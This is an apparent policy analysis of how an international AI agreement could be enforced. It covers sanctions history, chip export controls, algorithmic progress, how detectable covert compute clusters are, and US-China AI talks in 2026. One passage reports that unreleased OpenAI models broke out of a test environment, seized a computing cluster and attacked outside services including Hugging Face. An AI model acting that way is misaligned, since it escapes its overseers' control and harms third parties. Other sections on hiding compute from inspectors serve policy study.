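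The 2015 deal mainly delayed Iran's ability to build a bomb. American officials estimated that it lengthened Iran's breakout time, here meaning the time needed to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions, even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. Miller argued in a 2019 set of recommendations that sanctions will stay useful against nuclear programmes only if governments that strike a bargain get prompt and meaningful relief.

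On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, and the sanctions returned a month later. The legal mechanism worked on schedule, but the three governments had waited six years after Iran's first breaches to use it. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

Sanctions have still not settled the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. An interim agreement in June 2026 included inspections, but Iran said inspectors could visit its enrichment sites only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). JNS's *Iran* reports that in late November Iran's nuclear chief demanded that the IAEA first condemn the attacks on those sites. Talks have stalled because the United States wants written guarantees that Iran will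 eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. Iran's foreign minister says the stockpile will not leave the country (JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*).

The United States has also eased sanctions under pressure from the oil market. Peez notes that in May 2026 the Trump administration temporarily waived some restrictions on buying Iranian oil to limit the cost of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Iran still has no known nuclear weapon 24 years after its programme came to light, and sanctions probably helped to slow the programme. An AI agreement that needed a decision within months could not rely on sanctions like these.

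### Penalties after the first test

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998. It had never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, so it broke no treaty commitment, which makes the case a fairly close parallel to a jump in AI capability that breaks no rules. But a 1994 US law, the Glenn Amendment, already required sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device, and President Bill Clinton imposed them two days after the 11 May tests.

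Pakistan, also outside the treaty, could see that it would face sanctions if it followed India in testing nuclear weapons, but it did so on 28 May anyway. Its leaders cared more about matching a neighbouring rival that had just shown it had the bomb than about losing American loans and aid.

The penalties soon became inconvenient for the United States. In July 1998 Congress exempted food exports so that American farmers would not lose sales. Hufbauer cites this as an example of a government protecting its sanctions from a domestic backlash. President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan in September 2001, when he needed their help after the attacks of 11 September. Neither country had given up its weapons, and by 2008 the United States had opened the way for civilian nuclear trade with India.

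North Korea faced far broader pressure. It first tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017, despite UN measures that eventually banned its main exports and capped its oil imports. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) finds that policies against the programme had limited success when they included economic and political incentives. Trump's summits with Kim Jong-un in 2018 and 2019 reduced tension at first but neither halted nor slowed the programme, according to *Getting the Balance Right* (Fourth Freedom Forum, 2021).

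| Target | Trigger | First sanctions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Terrorism, mainly the Lockerbie bombing | UN, 1992 | Gave up its programmes in December 2003, more than eleven years later |
| Iran | Secret nuclear work exposed in August 2002 | UN, December 2006 | Accepted limits in July 2015, after nearly thirteen years; the deal later broke down |
| India | Nuclear test, 11 May 1998 | United States, two days later | Kept its weapons; waiver in September 2001 |
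| Pakistan | Nuclear test, 28 May 1998 | United States, within days | Kept its weapons; waiver in September 2001 |
| North Korea | Nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | UN, five days later | Kept its weapons; sanctions still in force |

The fastest sanctions in the table achieved the least. They followed nuclear tests, which are easy to detect and condemn, so governments acted within days. But by then the weapon existed, and giving it up would have meant losing a deterrent. Agreed triggers for sanctions solve only the problem of delay, which is a reason to tie them to early warning signs, as Wagman proposes.

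But the comparison probably exaggerates the importance of timing. According to Miller, the states that get as far as a test are the most determined and least vulnerable, so earlier pressure might not have stopped them either. The United States sanctioned Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1990, eight years before Pakistan's first nuclear test.

### Chip controls as a strategic embargo

American controls on AI chips are the closest existing test of what an AI coalition might do. They fit what Pape calls a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military power. Economic sanctions, as he defines them, try to impose pain until the target changes a policy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI and that restricting semiconductors is only the means. The controls should therefore be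 judged by how much computing power they have denied China.

The United States introduced the main controls in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, made H200 sales possible. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. It also requires an independent laboratory to check each shipment, and buyers must screen their customers so that nobody on a restricted list uses the chips remotely.

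Critics thought this gave away too much. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. So far China has wanted very few. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing has kept out hardware that Washington was willing to sell because it wants to build up its own chipmakers, so part of China's shortage is self-imposed.

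### Smuggled chips and rented chips

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips. According to Quartz (2026), this appeared to let Chinese companies obtain restricted processors through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later BIS said that chip exports to any company headquartered in China needed a licence, wherever the chips were going, and had needed one since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

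Guidance from BIS (2026) also let operators acting in good faith keep running the chips they had installed. A one-year enforcement gap can therefore add to a country's computing power for as long as the chips last.

Smuggling causes the same kind of permanent loss. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot know how China obtains and uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. That would seriously weaken an agreement with a numerical limit. If inspectors' estimate of a country's chips could be wrong by a few hundred thousand, the country could hide a major training cluster within that error.

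Rented computing is easier to take back. The American licence rule for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026. While Washington was still considering the change, an analyst told NDTV that enforcing it would mean monitoring data centres in several countries, including Japan and much of Southeast Asia.

The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The rule is only a few weeks old, and a company in Moonshot's position has an interest in making the controls sound either crippling or futile. But if the estimate is right, cutting off rented chips would slow Moonshot's work without stopping it, adding about six months to each major release. That delay is nearly as long as the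 American lead, and it would come far faster than anything sanctions achieved against Iran.

### What China has built anyway

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is building one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The constraint is the chips rather than the electricity supply. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power, so a Chinese site would have only 40% of the computing capacity of a site that used them and had the same power supply.

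These figures imply that Colossus 2 has more than a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* put China's stock in April 2026 at 2.5 to 2.8 million. A single American site may therefore have more than 40% as much computing power as all of China had then.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei looks even larger in production. Memory is the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would make its total output of computing power about a hundred times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Part of Huawei's current production also depends on processors that TSMC made before the controls tightened, and that stockpile will run out.

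By Pape's test for an embargo, the controls have achieved a lot, but their effect on Chinese AI models is much less clear. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected China to match American models that year, while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing power. China didn't quite catch up, but a lag of about seven months is small for a country with so few chips. Its developers have partly made up for the shortage by using more efficient methods and learning from American models. The small lag doesn't show that the controls failed, because China might have caught up or moved ahead without them.

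Four years of increasingly strict controls have left China with a small fraction of American computing capacity, but still far more than it would need to break the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of that size in under nine hours.

The Horinger estimate is more encouraging for inspectors. Epoch AI relied largely on satellite images. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* explains that Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment to work out how much heat the site could remove, then used that to estimate its power supply. Epoch AI also estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales and checked its power figure against the site's substation and backup generators. Outsiders could do this without China's permission,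 though probably not for a small hidden cluster.

### Rare earths and the speed of retaliation

China has shown that it can do economic damage much faster. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, drones and guided missiles. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Ford briefly closed a plant in Chicago. On 12 May the two governments agreed a truce, and the United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%.

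The second round was directly about export controls. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists, which would have covered thousands more Chinese businesses. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including on some goods made abroad with Chinese material. When Trump and Xi met on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its new measures for a year.

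Withholding rare earths worked so quickly partly because factories use them up, since each new car needs new magnets. AI chips last for years, so a buyer that is cut off can keep using the ones it has. Of the things a coalition could withhold, rented computing is the most similar to rare earths because the buyer needs a continuing supply.

China also demanded much less than an AI agreement would require. It wanted lower tariffs and the suspension of a new rule, and Washington could grant both without giving up anything it considered vital. In Hufbauer's data, sanctions since 1970 have succeeded in 16 of 35 cases when the goal was a modest change of policy, and in 15 of 53 when the goal was to weaken a country's military, stop a military adventure or force another major change. Ending an AI project that a government believes will decide its future security would belong in the second group.

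The threat of retaliation also affects enforcement of controls that remain in place. NDTV reported in September that the administration had held back from tougher action against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia, and that its main difficulty in dealing with China was avoiding further rare-earth restrictions. The November rule suggests this restraint has limits.

### Applying the record to an agreement

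China has no obligation it could fulfil to get the chip controls lifted, so its continued AI development is weak evidence of how it would respond to a penalty for breaking a promise. An agreement, by contrast, could state what would trigger sanctions and what would end them. That should help, because Peez finds that narrow, precise goals are easier to achieve than vague, ambitious ones. The United States would also have to keep its word about sanctions relief, which it did not do with Iran.

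The evidence on smuggling and hardware is easier to apply, but it may understate how well a joint agreement could be enforced. Most smuggled AI chips are meant for Chinese buyers, and Chinese authorities have had no reason to help stop the trade. If China were a founder of the agreement and wanted its limits to hold, the main destination for smuggled chips would be inside the coalition. An embargo on a third country would then be much easier to enforce than the present controls.

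The weapons cases are a poor guide to a breach by either founder. The economies of Libya, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea were tiny compared with those of the countries sanctioning them, and India's was still small in 1998. Felbermayr and colleagues find that governments are more likely to sanction countries much smaller than themselves, so the datasets contain few cases between countries of similar size. Those few include the rare-earth disputes of 2025, when the United States was the target and backed down twice.

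Sanctions against China would need Europe and Japan to take part, and Peez finds that coordination between the United States and Europe is declining steeply. Sanctions against the United States would need many of its allies to side with China.

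## How large, fast and visible a capability jump would be

Sanctions and chip controls take months or years to work. Whether that is too slow depends on how large a capability jump would be, how soon other governments would notice it, and how quickly the country responsible could use it to gain power. No country has made such a jump while bound by an AI agreement, so most of the evidence comes from companies competing openly.

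### What a fixed amount of compute buys

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress by combining 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. On that scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

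C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Within each generation, models of several sizes were trained with the same methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

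At that rate, a developer that stayed under a fixed compute cap for two years could then build a system that would have taken 36 times the permitted compute when the parties signed. Better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, more than half the recent pace.

The estimate is rough, because k varies a lot between Llama generations, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Ho and his co-authors also get a central figure of nine when they track the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. That figure may be the better guide for an agreement, since a violator short of chips would look for the most efficient method. The table compares these rates with the two ends of the range that Barnett cites.

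| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | Time until a 10²⁴ cap allows what 10²⁶ allows today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | 81 times | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

The last row is unlikely to hold for long. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks much more efficient by comparison.

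Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

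Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a hard limit on training compute. One sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Under either 10²⁷ limit, Anthropic could have trained most of this year's Claude models, but would have needed a licence for any above 10²⁵. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ misses some capable models, and the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

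### Whether a cap would slow better methods too

The sixfold rate comes from a period when the industry's compute was growing quickly, and that growth may have caused much of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both innovations produce larger gains in larger training runs, and the compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If compute had stayed flat, the same ideas would have produced much smaller gains.

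*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on spending on compute, so when compute grows more slowly, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The model assumes that better software cannot keep producing still better software without more chips.

A small covert project could also gain far less from a new idea than a large laboratory would, because some ideas improve efficiency more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. But Davidson doubts that this dependence on scale would do much to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. He thinks companies probably measure their progress every few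 months at the scale they are then using, so their estimates of progress are not badly inflated.

Algorithmic progress would therefore probably be slower than sixfold a year under a cap, though nobody has measured how much slower. It would not stop, because a cap on single training runs would still let developers run many small experiments, and Kaplan's models show how much they can achieve below 10²⁶ FLOP.

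### The size of past jumps

An average rate can hide sudden gains. The clearest example is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Kaplan that compare models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

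| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI raised the score by 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 with no improvement in pretraining. Anthropic's leading models were gaining about 13.6 points a year before April 2026, according to company figures quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*. At that rate, the step to o1 would have taken almost fourteen months, but it took about seven. A limit based on pretraining loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

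Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is a more recent case. It scored 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that its ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but found it unclear how much it helps in practice with discovering them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers more ordinary explanations for the jump, including noise, catching up with rivals and a larger training run. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, scored only about one point above the old trend.

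These jumps were worth months of progress, far less than the sudden leap to superintelligence that some people fear. But the American lead over China is only about seven months, so another jump of this size could erase that lead if China made it, or double it if the United States did.

Progress can also be much more abrupt in one field than on a general index. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when, after one upgrade, the models began answering long-standing questions one after another. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The parties to an agreement might therefore track general capability accurately and still fail to foresee a new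 ability in hacking or weapons design.

It is hard to define how large a capability jump is. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no available measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does. A five-point gain might therefore mean a very small change in capability in one range and a great change in another.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A much larger jump would probably need AI systems to take over much of the research. The most detailed look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval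 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

How much of this comes from AI is less certain. METR guessed about 80%, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's guess carried wide uncertainty and that researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90%. METR's estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

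The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic may instead have sped up because it got the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance were accelerating the whole industry, the frontier should have sped up twice, but each company seems to have sped up once. If this explanation is right, the faster pace might last, but it would not cause further acceleration.

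Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its work. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed an unusually strong model to more compute and organisational investment. The News International reported that by late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Those gains may have come after the October analysis, but he was also describing a product his company sells.

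In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested the more demanding skill of invention by asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest.

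These results are compatible with METR's, because a model that can't invent a good training method may still help a researcher test ten of them. The evidence so far supports a faster pace of progress with people still in charge, perhaps up to twice the previous pace at a leading company. If a leader progressed at twice its follower's speed, a seven-month lead would grow to fourteen months after seven months, which is serious but gives others some time to react. The pace could rise further. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and METR saw no clear bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that judgement.

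### What outsiders would notice

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly analysts could detect an acceleration in AI progress from public benchmarks. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method detected them all, more than three-quarters of its alarms would still be false. Such alarms are reliable enough for deciding where to send inspectors, but not for imposing sanctions.

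Real accelerations have taken longer to establish. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024. Two years later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration on three of four measures and none on the fourth. A government that waited for all four measures to agree would have waited longer than most of the response windows in Gan's model.

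The best models have also become harder to test. METR's central estimate was that the longest software task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete would take a human 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

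Public tests cannot cover models that companies haven't released. The Institute for Progress noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own figures suggested a new, higher trend. METR's later estimate included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that results from the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. Foreign governments relying on released products would have seen much less of the acceleration than METR did.

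Inspectors inside the company would see more, but their governments might not learn what they saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish defended this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. The same problem would arise if Chinese inspectors found a breakthrough in an American laboratory, because the detail they needed to convince Beijing might be enough to copy it.

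Disagreement can persist even with access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If an international agreement tied penalties to such a threshold, rivals would have the same dispute with much more at stake.

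Governments may also suspect a jump that hasn't happened. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans are still unsettled by the surprise of DeepSeek and suspect China of having a secret advantage that benchmarks miss, although evaluations consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Better tests would do little to relieve that suspicion, because it rests on the belief that the tests are missing something.

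### The enforcement breaking point

Limits on hardware avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can look for chips without judging what a model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which a given policy stops working. In their analysis, as the threshold falls, detection of unknown facilities fails first, while the supply of new chips and the chips in known facilities remain easy enough to track.

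When a state isn't hiding its facilities, outsiders can detect most of those with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. Smaller ones are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide to an owner. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for.

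A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. It could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about three days, or a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 290 days.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Any of these facilities could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month, so searching for hidden sites cannot enforce such a limit by itself. Enforcement has to rely mainly on tracking chips before anyone can hide them. A limit of 10²⁶ leaves more time for detection today, since a facility small enough to escape notice would need most of a year or longer to reach it. But if methods improved sixfold a year, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s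 could do that in eight days, and one of 1,000 in eighty.

These times are lower limits, because developers also need compute for failed experiments, reinforcement learning and testing. The 10,000 figure is also uncertain, because Koopmanschap and Barten took it from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that governments have already agreed to let each other look for such sites.

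### What a covert project could do

Plan A's median estimate is that a competent hidden Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. With the 20.2 million chips that exist now, that would be about 100,000 chips, the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. In the scenario's version of 2029, the world has around 200 million H100-equivalents, and the same share would be about 1 million.

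A project that size would be powerful in absolute terms but weak relative to much larger rivals. One branch of the scenario assumes half a million H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. Under the formula from Ho and colleagues, a developer with one two-hundredth of a rival's compute and equally good methods is about 0.89 units less capable, or 1.6 years behind at the frontier's recent pace.

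The covert project could close that gap while the open projects stayed at Plan A's ceiling. It would need about three years to make up 0.89 units through better methods alone at the industry's rate of 0.3 units a year, or longer if it could not read the industry's research. One of Plan A's authors estimates that 38% of the progress made under the deal would reach covert projects if companies published nearly all their methods. The figure falls to 24% if a selected group of researchers and auditors sees the work and passes on only what safety requires, and to 7% under strict isolation.

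The same author puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal, or coming close enough to force the parties to act, at around 20% over the first ten years. This is a personal judgement that already allows for the chance that neither side attempts a serious covert project, and it is high for someone who supports the plan. A co-author thinks the deal is about 50% likely to break down or degrade significantly in the same period, so the Plan A team worries more about open collapse than about secret cheating.

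### From a better model to national power

A country that trains a superior model gains little until it runs the model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. At that rate, a project with one two-hundredth of the world's compute would need about nine years of efficiency gains to run as many agents as the rest of the world does today. A covert project could therefore match the best models long before it could run as many copies as its rivals.

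A major power that makes a capability jump openly can use all its chips to exploit it. The United States has perhaps seven times as much computing power as China, so it would gain far more from the same discovery. An agreement might therefore need to require a faster response to an American breakthrough than to a Chinese one, which would be awkward to write into a treaty between equals.

Factories and armies change more slowly than software. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises the assumption that a lead in AI models would let China dominate democracies militarily. A country with better models would still have to mine the materials for drones, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to where a war might be fought. China is strong in manufacturing, so it might gain more from a modest improvement in AI than a rival with better models and fewer factories. In either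 country, turning better AI into military power would take years, long enough for sanctions to do some damage.

Bauschard makes an exception for a gap in cyber capability that lets one country attack another's weapons and infrastructure when the target cannot detect the attacks, counter them or recover. A country could gain that kind of advantage without building new factories. IFP recounts that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had deployed the models for that purpose. A government that deliberately used a model for such attacks could start on the day the model was ready.

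A capability jump may be fastest in cryptography. In December 2026 the US government and several leading technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after what Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes as recent cryptographic advances. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had told the government about weaknesses they found, say there is no immediate danger to the public and have restricted access to the findings. A state that made such a discovery in secret could immediately start reading its rivals' messages, including any encrypted traffic it had already recorded. The rivals would have no warning comparable to a missile launch, and replacing encryption across an economy takes years.

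The advantage could fade as defenders repaired their systems, and a leader that used it too openly would reveal it. But before then, it might weaken enforcement directly. Under the chip licences that Aarne and Petrie describe, a country that could forge its rival's digital signature could license its own chips, and the rival might still believe that the lock worked.

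## Whether governments would pay the cost of enforcement

Every enforcement method depends on a government deciding to use it. The earlier worked example used a 0.7 chance that other states would act on a violation, which assumes that they would usually accept lost trade, complaints from their own companies and the risk of retaliation. American and Chinese conduct in 2026 suggests a lower figure, although neither government has yet had a real AI agreement to enforce.

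### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they agreed only that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they named the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and set the next meeting for November at the latest. They also agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

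Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the two governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on accidents that do serious harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A laboratory could make a large capability jump without causing any such incident, so the other government might get no warning of the jump through the channel.

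In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA. Xi himself called more broadly for cooperation to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

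Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* observes. They would also have to define which operations count and how much human involvement is enough. For example, an officer who approves a machine-generated target list in ten seconds is involved in the decision, but probably not in the way most people would want.

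These commitments are shallow, as Downs and his colleagues use the term, because they require little beyond what each government would do anyway. McGuire, the former White House official who wants to widen the American lead before bargaining, said at a panel discussion that the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on, given their relationship. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

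According to CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, the Board of Trade that the US and Chinese presidents created in May seems intended for "non-sensitive goods", which leaves AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". That makes it easier to agree on farm goods, but a dispute over AI could still disrupt trade. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A penalty imposed this winter for an AI violation would therefore come during trade negotiations.

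### The Moonshot case

The closest thing to a test of American willingness to enforce in 2026 was the case of Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. On 22 July, American officials accused it of building Kimi K3 by distillation, or training on the outputs of another model, in this case Anthropic's Fable 5. Bessent then warned that Washington was considering sanctions, according to Shafaqna (2026).

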